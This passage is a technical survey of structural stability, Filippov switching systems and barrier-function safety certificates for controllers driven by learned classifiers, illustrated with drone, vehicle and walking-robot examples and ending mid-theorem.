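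The mathematician Aleksei Filippov supplied rules for motion at the surface, and systems that follow them bear his name. Let the switching curve be the set where a function f is zero, with vector field X where f is positive and Y where f is negative. Write Xf for the rate at which f increases under X, which is the scalar product of X with the gradient of f. Each part of the curve then belongs to one of three types:

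| Type of arc | Condition | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Sewing | Xf and Yf have the same sign | The state crosses the curve |
| Sliding | Xf < 0 and Yf > 0 | Both fields push the state onto the curve, and it moves along it |
| Escaping | Xf > 0 and Yf < 0 | Both fields push the state away from the curve |

On a sliding arc, the velocity is the weighted average λX + (1 − λ)Y that points along the curve, which requires λ = Yf / (Yf − Xf). For the vehicle on the line with a push of 0.2, λ is 0.6. The controls −1 and +1 then have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the average control is −0.2, which cancels the push and keeps the vehicle at rest at s. The rule describes an ideal switch, without delay or measurement noise.

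Filippov's rule creates a new kind of equilibrium at points of the curve where X and Y point in opposite directions, which makes the determinant det[X, Y] zero. Pessoa and Sotomayor call such an equilibrium hyperbolic if the derivative of the determinant along the curve is non-zero there.

### Two classifiers for a drone

Their condition helps to explain why a drone drifts when its labels depend on heading alone. Consider a simplified drone on a straight trail with only two labels, "turn left" and "turn right". Its offset d and heading ψ, both positive to the left, follow

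dd/dt = v sin ψ and dψ/dt = ±ω,

where v is the forward speed and ω the turning rate.

Suppose the classifier uses only the heading and switches at ψ = 0. Both labels push the state towards the line ψ = 0, where the drone flies parallel to the trail at whatever offset it has. Every point on this line is an equilibrium, and none is hyperbolic because det[X, Y] is zero all along the line. If the camera is mounted one degree askew, so that the label switches at ψ = 1°, the drone holds that heading and drifts sideways at v sin 1°. At 2 m/s this is 3.5 cm/s, so a drone that starts on the centre line exceeds an offset of 0.5 m after about 14 seconds.

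A classifier that also uses the offset can switch on the line ψ = −kd, where k is a positive constant. The further the drone is from the centre line, the more steeply it heads back. If it can turn fast enough to stay on the switching line, its offset follows dd/dt = −v sin(kd) and shrinks to zero. The determinant along the line is −2ωv sin(kd). Its slope at d = 0 is −2ωvk, which is not zero, so the equilibrium is hyperbolic. The same camera error now only moves the equilibrium. With k = 1 radian per metre, the drone settles 1.7 cm from the centre line.

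The two classifiers look equally good when the camera is perfectly mounted and the drone starts on the centre line. Analysing the pattern of motion reveals the difference between them without any flights in a changed environment, which makes structural stability appealing in practice for learned controllers.

### Theorems for discontinuous systems

The theory for planar Filippov systems is well developed. *Generic behavior of a piecewise smooth vector field with non-smooth switching surface* (2016) credits Kozlova with the first study of their typical behaviour, in 1984. *Generic bifurcations of low codimension of planar Filippov Systems* (Guardia, Seara and Teixeira, 2011) rigorously proves which of them are structurally stable near a given point of the switching curve. For systems that are not structurally stable, *One-Parameter Bifurcations in Planar Filippov Systems* (Kuznetsov, Rinaldi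 and Gragnani, 2003) surveys how the pattern of motion can change when a single parameter varies.

A result for a whole region needs conditions on trajectories as well as on points. Pessoa and Sotomayor obtain one by smoothing the jump. They take a smooth function φ that rises from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from −1 to 1, and replace the two fields by

Z_ε = (1 − φ(f/ε)) Y + φ(f/ε) X.

The field Z_ε equals X or Y except in a strip of half-width ε (measured by f) around the switching curve, where it blends them. Pessoa and Sotomayor's conditions resemble those of Andronov and Pontryagin, but they also cover motion through and along the curve. For example, a saddle connection may start in one region, cross or follow the switching curve, and end in another region. If X and Y are polynomial fields that satisfy the conditions, Z_ε is structurally stable for every small enough ε. Pessoa and Sotomayor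 also show that typical pairs of polynomial fields satisfy these conditions.

For the vehicle on the line, the smoothed velocity is w + 1 − 2φ((x − s)/ε). When w lies between −1 and 1, the velocity is zero only where φ equals (1 + w)/2. The velocity decreases as x increases through that point, so the equilibrium is hyperbolic. Smoothing replaces the resting point at the switch with an ordinary equilibrium nearby.

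However, the conclusion applies to the smoothed loop, and a classifier that outputs one of two labels has no blending strip. An engineer could create one by mixing the two control inputs according to the classifier's confidence. An abrupt switch requires a theorem about the discontinuous system itself.

Such theorems are weaker for systems with three state variables. Gomide and Teixeira (2017), in *On Structural Stability of 3D Filippov Systems*, study whether the motion near the entire switching surface keeps its pattern, a property they call semi-local structural stability. They completely characterise the systems that have it, but conclude that the property is not generic, so a designer cannot assume that a typical three-dimensional system has it. Euzébio, Teixeira and Tonon (2026), in *Generic one-parameter families of 3-dimensional Filippov Systems*, establish that a large class of such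 families is open and dense, but their analysis is local, covering only the surroundings of typical singular points.

Corners in the switching surface are a further difficulty, because most of this work assumes that the surface is smooth. A single two-label classifier often produces a smooth boundary, but classifiers with more labels usually combine several binary ones, whose boundaries can cross, as they do for a drone with separate heading and offset labels. *Dynamics and Stability of Non-Smooth Dynamical Systems with Two Switches* (2020) treats two crossing surfaces. To the author's knowledge, characterising global structural stability through simple conditions was an open problem, and the paper instead derives semi-local conditions for fields that are constant or affine (linear plus a constant) in each region.

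### The argument of 2017

Poonawala and Topcu brought these ideas to classifiers in a paper subtitled "A hybrid-systems approach". A hybrid system combines continuous motion with switches between discrete modes, and researchers had already studied structural stability in such systems. In *Structural stability of hybrid systems* (2001), for instance, Simic, Johansson and colleagues join the modes of a hybrid system into one piecewise-smooth state space and define structural stability there.

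Later papers report only the outline of the 2017 argument. According to Poonawala and colleagues, it models the loop as a switched or hybrid system in which the classifier's parameters determine the switching surfaces. Neither they nor Battistelli and Tesi give the wording of the theorem, its assumptions or the accompanying example.

The labels and their control laws turn the training environment into a piecewise-smooth system. If this system is structurally stable, every system with sufficiently similar vector fields has the same pattern of motion. So if the controller works in training because of that pattern, it also works in the environments that produce those similar systems.

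Robustness analysis of a classifier usually tries to show that a small disturbance of the input leaves the label unchanged, as Poonawala and colleagues note. But in a closed loop, the measurement may change a great deal as the system moves, and the label is supposed to change with it. An argument based on the pattern of motion allows for this switching, and can hold even if some labels near a switching surface are wrong, provided that the surface moves only a little.

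The last of the three steps matters most for safety, because a topological pattern records which trajectories lead where but contains no distances. Whether a state is unsafe depends on its position.

### The same pattern without safety

The vehicle on the line is an example of the problem. Let w = 0, and compare loops on the interval from −2 to 2, which is larger than the safe set from −1 to 1. Every trajectory leads to a single resting point, which is at 0 when s = 0 and at 1.2, outside the safe set, when s = 1.2. Let h be the map that stretches the interval from −2 to 0 onto the one from −2 to 1.2 and squeezes the interval from 0 to 2 onto the one from 1.2 to 2. This map carries the trajectories of the first loop onto those of the second, so the two loops are topologically equivalent.

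But with s = 1.2, the vehicle leaves the safe set from every starting point inside it. The map h preserves the pattern of motion by moving points up to 1.2 units, which is more than the distance from the middle of the safe set to either end.

Both loops are also structurally stable if we measure changes separately for each label's field and for the switching point. After any change of less than 1 in either field, the vehicle still heads for s from both sides, so there is still exactly one resting point. We therefore can't use structural stability to determine whether a loop is safe, or how much a safe loop can change before it becomes unsafe. For example, the loop with s = 0.999 has the same pattern of motion as the loop with s = 0, but it becomes unsafe if the switching point moves by 0.002.

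### Safety without a stable pattern

A safe set can also be invariant when the loop is not structurally stable. With the fan at full power (s = 0, w = 1), the safe set is invariant and every state to the right of 0 is an equilibrium. But at w = 0.999 a vehicle to the right of 0 moves slowly back towards 0, and at w = 1.001 it moves slowly away. Arbitrarily small changes in w therefore alter the pattern of motion, so the loop is not structurally stable.

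In this example, safety is as fragile as the pattern, but it becomes more robust than the pattern if the vehicle has a third label, "stay", with control 0 for positions between −0.5 and 0.5. In still air, every state in this band is an equilibrium. A constant push of 0.01 moves the vehicle slowly to 0.5, where the neighbouring control law stops it, and a push of −0.01 moves it to −0.5. The slightest wind changes the pattern, but the safe set stays invariant for every constant push of magnitude less than 1.

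| Loop | Structurally stable | Safe set invariant | Still invariant after any small enough change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, w = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| s = 1.2, w = 0 | Yes | No | No |
| s = 0, w = 1 | No | Yes | No |
| "Stay" label in the middle, w = 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

The loop with the "stay" label is safe because its velocity points inwards at both ends of the safe set. If the inward component of the velocity is at least some fixed positive value at every boundary point of a closed and bounded set, a small enough change cannot reverse it, whatever happens in the interior. Where a switching surface meets the boundary, the fields on both sides must satisfy this condition. The Andronov–Pontryagin criterion also requires the velocity to point inwards at the edge of its disc, and this requirement keeps the disc invariant. Its conditions on equilibria and saddle connections concern where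 trajectories go inside the disc.

Where the trajectories end up can still matter. The heading-and-offset classifier returns the drone to the middle of the trail, and structural stability helps show that it will do so under slightly different conditions. If only safety matters, however, requiring structural stability can rule out acceptable controllers, including any with a dead zone like the "stay" band.

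### Adding distances to the pattern

A pattern argument yields safety if the homeomorphism is close to the identity and the trajectories keep some distance from the unsafe states. Suppose that S is invariant in the training environment and that every state in S is more than ε away from the unsafe set U. Suppose also that h carries the training trajectories onto those of a new environment with the same U, and moves no point by more than ε. Then h(S) is invariant in the new environment and contains no unsafe states.

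The image h(S) is then invariant in the new environment, because a trajectory that starts in h(S) is the image of a training trajectory that never leaves S. For each x in S, h(x) lies within ε of x, and x is more than ε away from U, so h(x) is not unsafe. The new loop is therefore safe whenever it starts in h(S), which includes every state more than ε inside S.

The strong version of structural stability provides such an h. If the distance between S and U is r > 0, then for any positive ε < r there is a δ > 0 such that every environment within δ of the training environment has an h that moves points by at most ε. Every such environment is therefore safe in this sense. This is a form of the neighbourhood definition, with h(S) in place of S.

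When the switching point s is 0, the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant, since the vehicle moves left until it reaches 0 and stops. If the switching point moves to −0.05, the vehicle leaves this interval at its left end and stops at −0.05, so the invariant interval now runs from −0.05 to 1. The vehicle is still far from −1, so no accident follows, but a guarantee that it stays between 0 and 1 would be false.

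Requiring the curves to be close is weaker than requiring the trajectories to be close at each moment, because h ignores timing. A vehicle that follows the same line at half the speed can be far from its training position at a given time without visiting any new state. Close curves are enough for safety when the unsafe set is fixed, but if the set changes over time, for example as other vehicles move, arriving late at a familiar position can cause a collision.

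This argument needs a limit on how far points move, which not every theorem guarantees. The definition that Pessoa and Sotomayor use for the smoothed fields requires a homeomorphism that maps trajectories onto trajectories, but it sets no such limit. Even the strong version does not specify the size of δ, so it does not replace a numerical margin.

### A new obstacle

The argument also assumes that U stays the same. The neighbourhood definition measures only the distance between vector fields, and an obstacle can appear without changing them. Suppose someone puts a post 0.001 wide at 0.3 on the vehicle's line, and the sensor does not detect it. The vehicle's dynamics, labels and controls do not change, so the distance between the old and new vector fields is zero. But a vehicle that starts at 0.5 now hits the post after about 0.2 units of time. No choice of δ excludes this environment, because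 zero is smaller than every positive δ.

One might therefore also measure a change in the unsafe set, using the largest distance from any new unsafe state to the nearest old one. This works for obstacles that shift or grow. If a tree's edge moves by at most η, the argument still holds if the room exceeds ε + η. But the post at 0.3 is 0.7 away from the nearest old unsafe state, at 1. Making the post thinner does not reduce this distance, so a new obstacle in open space is a large change by this measure, however small the obstacle.

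Treating the obstacle as part of the state space leads to the same result. If a drone flies in a disc-shaped clearing and a tree occupies part of it, the states available to the drone form a disc with a hole. No homeomorphism maps a disc onto a disc with a hole of any size, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region.

Suppose instead that the sensor detects the tree and the controller steers around it. The vector field again changes by more than a small amount near the tree. If the drone would otherwise have flown straight into the tree at speed v, the controller must stop or reverse its forward motion at the trunk. This changes the velocity there by at least v, however thin the trunk is.

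The tree also changes the pattern of motion. Suppose the drone's velocity was uniform before the tree appeared, and now varies continuously with position and points away from the trunk everywhere on the trunk's edge. The velocity's direction makes one full turn around this edge, but none around a large circle where the flight is still undisturbed. In a continuous field, the number of turns can differ on the two loops only if there is an equilibrium between them. The uniform field had no equilibrium, so the tree creates one, however thin it is. This is typically a saddle, like those that separate passing on the left from passing on the right.

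Whether a new obstacle makes an unchanged controller unsafe depends on the obstacle's position relative to the trajectories. If the vehicle starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and its switching point stays within 0.1 of the middle, it never goes beyond ±0.5, so a large block that fills the line from 0.7 to 1 is harmless. Even a thin post at 0.3 is dangerous, because it lies within the range where the vehicle can move.

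## How large a change safety survives

Structural stability implies that small enough changes are harmless, but it does not give a bound on their size. A numerical bound is easier to get for safety than for the whole pattern of motion, because safety depends only on how the system moves at the boundary of the safe set.

Suppose the safe set S consists of the states where V(x) ≤ c, for some function V that is differentiable near the boundary V = c. In the training environment, the state moves with velocity F(x), so V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·F(x), where ∇V is the gradient. Suppose that at every boundary point

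∇V(x)·F(x) ≤ −m and |∇V(x)| ≤ L, with m > 0.

A new environment adds some change e to the velocity, of size at most δ. The product ∇V·e cannot exceed Lδ, so on the boundary

dV/dt = ∇V·F + ∇V·e ≤ −m + Lδ.

If δ is less than m/L, the right-hand side is negative, so V decreases at every boundary point and S is still invariant because no trajectory can leave it. The change e may vary with time and state, and only its size needs to be known. If δ equals m/L, V may have zero rate of change on the boundary. S is then still invariant if the new velocity is Lipschitz near the boundary, meaning that it does not vary too abruptly from one state to the next.

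For the vehicle on the line, take V = |x| and c = 1. In still air, V decreases at rate 1 at both ends of the interval and its gradient has size 1, so the margin is 1. The margin is exact here because any stronger constant push carries the vehicle out of the interval.

Choosing V = x² instead gives m = 2 and L = 2, and the same margin, because the ratio m/L measures how fast the state moves inwards across the boundary. This ratio is never larger than the lowest inward speed, but it can be smaller, since the slowest decrease in V and its steepest gradient may occur at different points.

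Control theorists call V − c a barrier function if it is positive on the unsafe states and at most zero on the initial ones. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (Maghenem, Ghanbarpour and Saoud, 2022) proves a version of the margin for differential inclusions, where the inequality has to hold for every possible velocity. Its constant is more conservative, with the smallest inward speed divided by 2√n, where n is the number of state variables.

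### A safe set with no margin

If m = 0, a set can be invariant and still have no margin. Maghenem and colleagues give the example dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ with the control u = x₂. The state circles the origin at a constant distance, so the unit disc is invariant. But any constant push in the x₁ direction, however weak, makes some trajectories leave the disc.

A delay has the same effect. Suppose the controller reads x₂ only at intervals and holds u constant in between. From the state (0, 1), the squared distance from the origin grows as 1 + t⁴/4 until the next reading, so the state leaves the disc at once, however short the interval. A camera also delivers separate frames, so a controller that acts on images needs a positive margin even in the environment where it was trained.

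Under the control u = x₂ − x₁, the function W = x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ satisfies dW/dt = −W, so m = 1 on the ellipse W = 1. The gradient of W has norm at most √6 there, so the margin is 1/√6, or about 0.41. The more cautious formula gives 0.14.

A push of 0.5 exceeds this margin, so the ellipse is no longer invariant. The state does not go far, however, because W falls faster further out. With a push of size δ, dW/dt is at most −W + δ√(6W), so the region W ≤ 6δ² is invariant. For δ = 0.5 this is an ellipse about 22% longer in every direction. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives general conditions under which a disturbance enlarges the invariant set in this way instead of destroying it. The larger set is acceptable only if it contains no unsafe state. The vehicle on the line has no larger invariant set of this kind, because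 its control does not grow with distance.

### A misplaced switching surface

The margin m/L measures changes of velocity near the boundary, so it is 1 for both the controller that switches at 0 and the one that switches at 0.9. But if a new camera mounting moves both switching points by 0.2, only the second controller becomes unsafe, because its control at x = 1 reverses.

A classifier-in-the-loop system therefore needs a second number, for how far its switching surfaces may move. Maghenem and Karaki (2022), in *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions*, cover both kinds of change with one number, ε, by perturbing both the velocity and the state at which it is evaluated by up to ε. The vehicle at x = 1 may then receive the control meant for any position between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Under this stricter test, the controller that switches at 0 tolerates any ε below 1, and the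 one that switches at 0.9 tolerates only values below 0.1. They also prove that a system is robustly safe in this sense exactly when it has a smooth barrier certificate, though the certificate may be hard to find.

Poonawala and colleagues published a training method in 2021 with separate allowances for the two kinds of change. They first design a classifier of the state for which they can prove invariance, then train a classifier of sensor readings to imitate it.

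### From labels to linear inequalities

The state classifier consists of hyperplanes w·x + r = 0, which are straight lines when there are two state variables. Together they divide the state space into flat-sided cells, and each cell gets one label.

Next, a short list of affine functions A_k x + a_k describes the motion under each label. The velocity may be any weighted average of their values. For "turn left" and "turn right", one constant velocity is enough, since the drone turns on the spot. For "go straight", the unknown curvature of the path makes the heading drift, and the list sets a lowest and a highest value for this drift.

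The proof covers only the velocities inside this bracket, so the bracket must be correct. The published formula multiplies the drift by the cosine of the largest heading, which is the cosine's smallest value, and so understates the maximum drift. Using the cosine's largest value, 1, and the figures from the canyon experiment (a curvature of up to 0.2 per metre, an offset of up to 0.5 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s) gives a heading drift of up to 0.11 radians per second. The drone turns at 0.15 radians per second, so it can still correct for this drift. The model also replaces sin ψ with ψ, which is accurate only for small headings.

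To allow for a misplaced switching surface, the method replaces each hyperplane with two parallel ones, w·x + r = Δ and w·x + r = −Δ, each a distance Δ/|w| from the original. Between them, the velocity may be any weighted average of the velocities that the labels on either side permit.

The safe set is a convex polygon (a polytope in higher dimensions). It consists of the states x where V(x) ≤ 1, and the function V equals p_i·x in the i-th of several cones around the origin. For the safe set in the canyon, V is the larger of |d|/0.5 and |ψ|/(π/2).

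It remains to show that V does not increase. Within one cone and one cell, a set of linear inequalities Gx + g ≥ 0 describes the states, and the condition is p·(Ax + a) ≤ 0 for every such x and every affine function on the list. These are infinitely many inequalities. Theorem 10 of the paper replaces them with a search for a single vector ν, with no negative entries, that satisfies

Gᵀν + Aᵀp = 0 and gᵀν + aᵀp ≤ 0.

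Such a vector is sufficient because the first equation turns p·Ax into −ν·Gx, and the second condition then gives

p·(Ax + a) ≤ −ν·(Gx + g) ≤ 0.

If the cell is nonempty, such a ν also exists whenever the condition holds. For fixed hyperplanes, finding ν is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. The method needs one ν for each combination of cone, cell and affine function.

In training, the method imposes these conditions only on the boundary, V = 1. This matters even for the vehicle on the line, because if it switches at 0, a strip around 0 contains states slightly to the right of 0 where the model allows the velocity +1, which would increase |x|. As long as |s| + Δ < 1, the strip does not reach the ends of the safe set, and the model allows only inward velocities there.

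The theorem is stated for a state classifier whose surfaces are exactly where the designer put them, but its proof works for any loop whose velocity always belongs to the widened model. The proof covers every arrangement of the neighbouring labels inside a strip, including isolated errors, as long as all labels outside the strips are as designed.

### Searching for the hyperplanes

In training, the hyperplanes are also unknown. The method minimises the sum of the |w| under two groups of constraints. The first group puts every labelled state on the correct side of each surface, with |w·x + r| at least 1, as in a support vector machine (a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between classes). The second group is the conditions on ν.

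The unknown hyperplanes appear in G, which multiplies the unknown ν, so the constraints are bilinear. Such problems are typically NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Poonawala and colleagues take gradient steps and, after each one, return to the permitted region by alternating between two easier problems. They fix the hyperplanes and solve for ν, then fix ν and solve for the hyperplanes.

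This procedure is not guaranteed to converge, so a failed search does not show that no safe classifier exists. If the search does succeed, the result can be trusted, because anyone can fix the hyperplanes it found and check the conditions with a linear program.

An earlier version (Poonawala et al., 2019) trained the classifier of sensor readings directly. It estimated the sensor map from data and replaced it with a linear approximation y ≈ Hx + h, which turns a flat boundary in the space of readings into a flat boundary in the state space. The method worked only for linear classifiers. It also added slack variables, which let the solver violate the decrease condition for a penalty. A solution then always exists, but it is a valid proof only if all the slacks are zero.

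The test of the 2019 version used a simulated quadrotor in a canyon, with laser scans of 420 readings and deliberately mislabelled data. The "go straight" example came from a drone 0.5 m off the centre line and heading 30 degrees outwards. A classifier trained on these labels alone crashed the drone on some runs, and on the others it switched between left and right turns without moving along the canyon. A classifier trained on the same data with the control constraints produced trajectories that settled near the centre line.

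The 2021 method can use any kind of classifier on the sensor readings, including a deep network, and needs no formula for the sensor map. But the certificate covers the state classifier, not the classifier that imitates it and flies the drone.

### The canyon experiment

The 2021 simulation used a straight canyon, 5 m deep and on average 1 m wide at the bottom. The laser scanner returned 200 distances over a field of view of 2 radians. To imitate the state classifier, Poonawala and colleagues recorded scans at 180 states, labelled each scan with the classifier's output and trained support vector machines on the labelled data. They set Δ to 0.05.

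The classifier trained on labels alone let the drone leave the safe set, and the one with the invariance constraints kept it inside. The paper shows one trajectory for each, which is enough to disprove invariance for the first classifier but is only weak evidence of it for the second. The paper states only that the constraints "appear" to make the set invariant. The simulation also doesn't test the allowance for curvature, because the canyon had no bends.

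The set in this experiment also has no margin against a crosswind. Theorem 10 requires only that V does not increase, and at one part of the boundary V does not decrease either. When the drone is 0.5 m off the centre line and heading outwards, it turns on the spot to avoid flying further out, so its inward speed is zero. A crosswind of 1 cm/s would push it out of the set, and it would drift about 10 cm in the 10 seconds or more it takes to turn through 90 degrees.

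Relabelling cannot repair this, because none of the three control laws moves the drone inwards from such a state. Changing the shape can repair it if the permitted offset shrinks as the heading points further outwards, because turning back then moves the state away from the slanted edge and the margin there is positive. The method allows such shapes, since V can describe any convex polygon around the origin.

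### Is the surface inside the strip?

The argument for the drone holds only if the deployed classifier's switching surfaces lie inside the strips. The method does not check this condition, and the position of the surfaces depends on the unknown sensor map.

The strips were narrow in the canyon. The labelled states at headings of 0 and 30 degrees lie on opposite sides of a surface, and w·x + r must change by at least 2 between them. A change of 0.05 therefore corresponds to at most 0.75 degrees of heading at a given offset. A sensor mounted one degree askew would move the surface out of the strip.

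The data were too sparse to ensure such accuracy even in an unchanged environment. The 180 states came from a unit square. If its sides are in radians and metres, neighbouring samples were typically about 0.07 radians (4 degrees) apart, and the square covers only about a third of the headings in the safe set. The position of the surface between and beyond the samples depends on how the support vector machine generalises.

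A new environment changes the sensor map while the classifier stays fixed, so the surfaces move by an amount that is not part of the training problem. They may also change in other ways. Glare, for instance, could produce a patch of wrong labels far from any surface, which no strip of moderate width would cover. To know whether the certificate still applies, the designer has to bound the new environment's effect on the classifier's input and then convert that bound into a distance between states.

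### Why not choose a large Δ?

The canyon set allows a much wider strip than the experiment used. Suppose the drone turns right when 3.82ψ + 4d is above 1, turns left when it is below −1, and flies straight otherwise, with ψ in radians and d in metres. This classifier labels the three training headings correctly. At an offset of 0.5 m with any outward heading, the expression is at least 2, so a strip with Δ below 1 does not reach the states where flying straight would take the drone out of the set. The strip does not reach the headings of ±90 degrees either, so the conditions hold for every Δ below 1. At a given offset, the surfaces could then be wrong by up to 15 degrees of heading instead of 0.75.

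The proof can fail even when the vehicle is safe, because the strip extends equally in both directions and the model allows the worst label everywhere inside it. Suppose the vehicle on the line switches at 0.9, and new environments can only move this point towards the middle, as far as 0.7. The vehicle is safe in all of them. But a strip wide enough to contain 0.7 also contains 1.1, so the model allows the vehicle to move right at x = 1, and the proof fails.

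Safety is harder to prove with several surfaces. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four cells, and their strips divide it into nine. In the cell where the strips overlap, the velocity may be a mixture of what all four original cells permit. As Δ grows, the strips eventually cover the whole boundary. The proof can then succeed only if each control law would keep the state inside wherever the classifier might choose that law, which makes the classifier of little use.

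Poonawala and colleagues, whose example has two state variables, also expect the amount of computation to become significant as that number increases.

### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

A designer who is more worried about the dynamics than about the labels can learn the barrier function itself. Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, start from an estimated model f̂ of the velocity and a bound e on its error, which may differ from state to state. They look for a function h that is at least zero on the safe set and a control input that satisfies

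∇h·f̂ − |∇h| e ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, h = 0 and the condition requires an inward speed of at least e. This is the m/L margin again, with a separate allowance at each state. Inside the set, the state may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as h falls.

A second condition covers sudden jumps in the state, such as when a walking robot's foot hits the ground. It requires h to be high enough after the predicted jump that an error in the prediction cannot make h negative.

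A neural network represents h and is trained on trajectories from an expert controller. At every recorded state, the left side of the inequality must exceed the right by a surplus γ. If this surplus cannot change faster than a rate K from one state to the next, it stays non-negative within a distance γ/K of each sample. (If the system also depends on time, the samples must be closer.) The guarantee then also covers the whole region between the samples.

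This requires a lot of data. For example, if γ = 0.1 and K = 2, every state must have a sample within 0.05 in each coordinate. Covering a unit cube then takes 10,000 samples with four state variables and a trillion with twelve. In practice, Robey and colleagues also train without enforcing the limits on rates of change, and check them afterwards.

The test system was a simulated two-legged walker with four state variables, descending a slope. The robust controller was trained with an error bound of 0.25, and the walker's steps were counted under random disturbances of up to 0.4, which is beyond what the certificate would cover. The robust controller took more steps on average than a learned controller without the error term. The controller without the error term was already much more robust than the expert whose data both had used, because the surplus γ provides some margin even when e is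 zero.

In another test, they varied the mass of the walker's hip between 9.25 and 10.75 around a nominal value of 10. This is a family of environments in the sense used earlier. They set the error bound to 0.1 and remark that computing the largest difference between the nominal dynamics and those for any mass in the range could give a more accurate bound. Without this calculation, the bound is an assumption, and the certificate is conditional on it.

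### Certificates for a set of dynamics

Checking a condition at samples and filling the gaps with a rate bound is one way to verify a network. Recent work divides the state space into boxes instead, and computes a bound for each box. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network for the controller and another for V. Their systems have the form

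dx/dt = f(x, u) + G d(t, x), with |d| ≤ ε(x),

where the matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance d affects directly. The disturbance is unknown, but the bound ε(x) is given. In the decrease condition they replace d with its worst case, which adds |∇V·G| ε(x) to the rate at which V changes.

V must decrease everywhere in the certified region except in a small ball around the target. The ball is excluded because a persistent disturbance can always push the state slightly off the target. The certificate then proves that the region is invariant and that the state ends up close to the target.

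An algorithm verifies the condition by computing a lower bound on the rate of decrease over a box. If the bound is too low, the algorithm splits the box in two and checks each half. Bounds on the curvature of V, and on how fast the curvature changes, tighten each estimate, so the algorithm needs fewer splits. The table gives the time taken to check the decrease condition on a graphics processor when V is a two-layer network.

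| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 seconds |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 8 minutes |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

The solver dReal, which many earlier papers used, did not finish the last three within limits of 4, 6 and 12 hours. The growth in the table also appears in the theory. In the worst case with n variables, halving the tolerance of the check multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ if the algorithm uses only a bound on the function's slope, and by 2^(n/2) if it also uses a bound on the curvature. These factors are 256 and 16 for the arm's eight variables, and would be 4,096 and 64 for the twelve of a full quadrotor.

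Wei and colleagues also describe an extension to uncertain parameters, such as an unknown load. V must then decrease for every parameter value in a given set. If the velocity is affine in the parameters and the set is a polytope, checking the corners is enough. Otherwise the algorithm has to split the parameter range as well as the state space, so each parameter adds as much computation as another state variable.

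Such methods sometimes certify only small changes. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) presents a certified controller for a planar model of a Segway, tested with every system parameter changed adversarially by up to 2%. The method checks the condition only on the boundary of the invariant set.

Training also has to include the disturbance. In two examples in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026), a network trained on the undisturbed system yields no certifiable region when verification includes the full disturbance. A controller's certificate can thus be valid for its training environment but give no guarantee for a slightly different one.

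None of these certificates for uncertain dynamics replaces the strips around the switching surfaces. Robey et al. and Wei et al. assume a continuous control law that acts on the state, whereas a classifier's control jumps. For the vehicle on the line, a wrong label treated as a disturbance would be twice the largest disturbance the safe set can withstand at its ends.

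## Noise at the boundary between two labels

A small measurement error can change the label, and so switch the controller to a different control law, only when the state is near a switching surface. The closer the state is to the surface, the smaller the error needed. The consequences depend on where the system goes while it stays near the surface.

The vehicle on the line is supposed to stay at the switching point, and in Filippov's ideal model it comes to rest there. A real controller reads its sensor at intervals, so the vehicle repeatedly overshoots and turns back. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. If every reading is off by at most e and the vehicle moves at most a distance d between readings, it eventually gets within e + d of the switching point and stays that close. With a switching point of 0, e = 0.1 and d = 0.01, that distance is 0.11, so the vehicle ends up at least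 0.89 from both ends of the safe set.

Chattering can still damage a machine. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which one learned controller swings up a pole on a cart and another balances it. It warns that careless switching between the two can wear out the actuators and destabilise the system.

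### A robot that has to choose a side

Suppose a robot drives at a constant forward speed v towards an obstacle of half-width r, and cannot stop. Let y be the robot's sideways offset from the line through the obstacle's centre, with positive values to the left. The controller receives y + n, where the error n is between -e and e, and e is smaller than r. The label is "pass left" if the measured offset is zero or positive and "pass right" otherwise, and the robot moves sideways in that direction at speed c.

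Without errors, the robot clears the obstacle if it starts at least vr/c in front of the obstacle. Under either label, the robot moves away from the line y = 0, so the line is an escaping arc in Filippov's classification and the robot should leave it by itself.

But while the true offset is smaller than e, the measured offset can have either sign. Suppose the sign is wrong at every reading. A robot slightly to the left of the line then gets the label "pass right" and crosses the line. On the right, it gets "pass left" and crosses back. Its offset never exceeds the larger of its initial offset and the distance it moves sideways between readings. If both are smaller than r, the robot hits the obstacle. A sensor that is ten times more accurate makes the dangerous strip around the line ten times narrower, but doesn't remove it.

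Not every error does this. A constant error only moves the switching surface sideways, and the robot escapes from the new surface as it did from the old one. If each reading has an independent random error, uniform between −e and e, the label is "pass left" with probability (e + y)/(2e). When readings are frequent, the robot's average sideways speed is then cy/e, so it still escapes, but later. With r = 0.3, e = 0.1, c = v = 1 and an initial offset of 0.001, it needs about 0.66 units of forward distance to clear the obstacle instead of 0.3.

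A trained network can produce the harmful pattern without any randomness. If it outputs −y instead of y for offsets smaller than 0.05, its error never exceeds 0.1, but the labels on both sides now point towards the line. This turns the escaping arc into a sliding one, and the robot slides into the obstacle.

### Why a better classifier does not help

Moving the switching surface does not solve the problem in general. In 2006, Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, proved that it arises for every pure state feedback, meaning every controller whose output depends only on the current measurement of the state. A classifier-in-the-loop system has this form, however large its network is. The theorem makes these assumptions:

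- The noise-free loop follows dx/dt = f(x). The function f may jump, but it is bounded on every bounded region. At least one solution starts from every state, and every solution continues forever.
- Sets M₁, M₂ and so on together cover an open region O. For the robot, M₁ contains the states from which it passes on the left, and M₂ those from which it passes on the right.
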